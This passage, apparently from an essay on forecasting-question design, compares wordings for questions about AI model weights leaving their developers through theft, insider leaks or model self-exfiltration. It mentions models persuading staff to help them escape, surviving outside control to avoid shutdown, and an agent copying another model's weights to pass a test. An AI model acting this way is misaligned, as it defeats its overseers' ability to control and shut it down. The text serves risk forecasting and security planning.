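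Separate questions can also produce forecasts that contradict each other. Metaculus doesn't force the forecasts in a group to be consistent, and with few forecasters the aim question could easily end up with a higher probability than its parent, in which case at least one forecast must be wrong. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* shows how hard it can be to interpret overlapping answers. Several organisations can resolve YES, and the listed prices add up to 365%. Some of the excess over 100% may be real overlap and some may be careless trading, but readers can't tell how much comes from each by looking at the prices alone.

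The parent question also has problems. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures. Here, the question could resolve YES because someone took a small, obsolete model that its developer had never bothered to publish. The Russian-actor question guards against this by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold can start to exclude models that matter, so it may be safer to require that the model was among the developer's three most capable when the weights left. If the question is traded for real money, an employee could also bet on YES and then leak the weights. Metaculus generally discourages questions that would give people a reason to commit crimes, but makes exceptions where the public interest is clear.

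### Which wording suits which reader

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* discusses questions whose literal wording departs from their intent, and says a proxy can be fine if it is informative enough about what the reader cares about. A draft question can therefore be a good proxy for only some readers.

Someone responsible for security should use the parent question, forecast at 10% in the example, because a stolen model is just as useful to a rival whoever copied it. If she is deciding how much to spend on training staff to resist manipulation, the last-choice draft is worth adding, but only alongside the aim question. A high forecast on the aim question and a low one under the last-choice rule would suggest that models are getting out by persuading people to help them knowingly.

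The aim question, at 3%, is the best fit for misalignment. The last-choice draft would exclude the persuaded insider, and the control draft would exclude any escape that ended in a quick shutdown or a capture. The aim question also counts an agent that takes another model's weights to pass a test, so a researcher interested only in self-exfiltration would need to add the condition that the weights were the model's own.

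The survival question, at 1%, is the one to use for containment. It can count a model that a thief deliberately released, which is an advantage here because such a model is no easier to shut down. However, 90 days is too long for emergency planning, since responders would want to act in the first few hours. They could ask the same question with a seven-day limit, though some of the models it counts would have run out of money by the eighth day.
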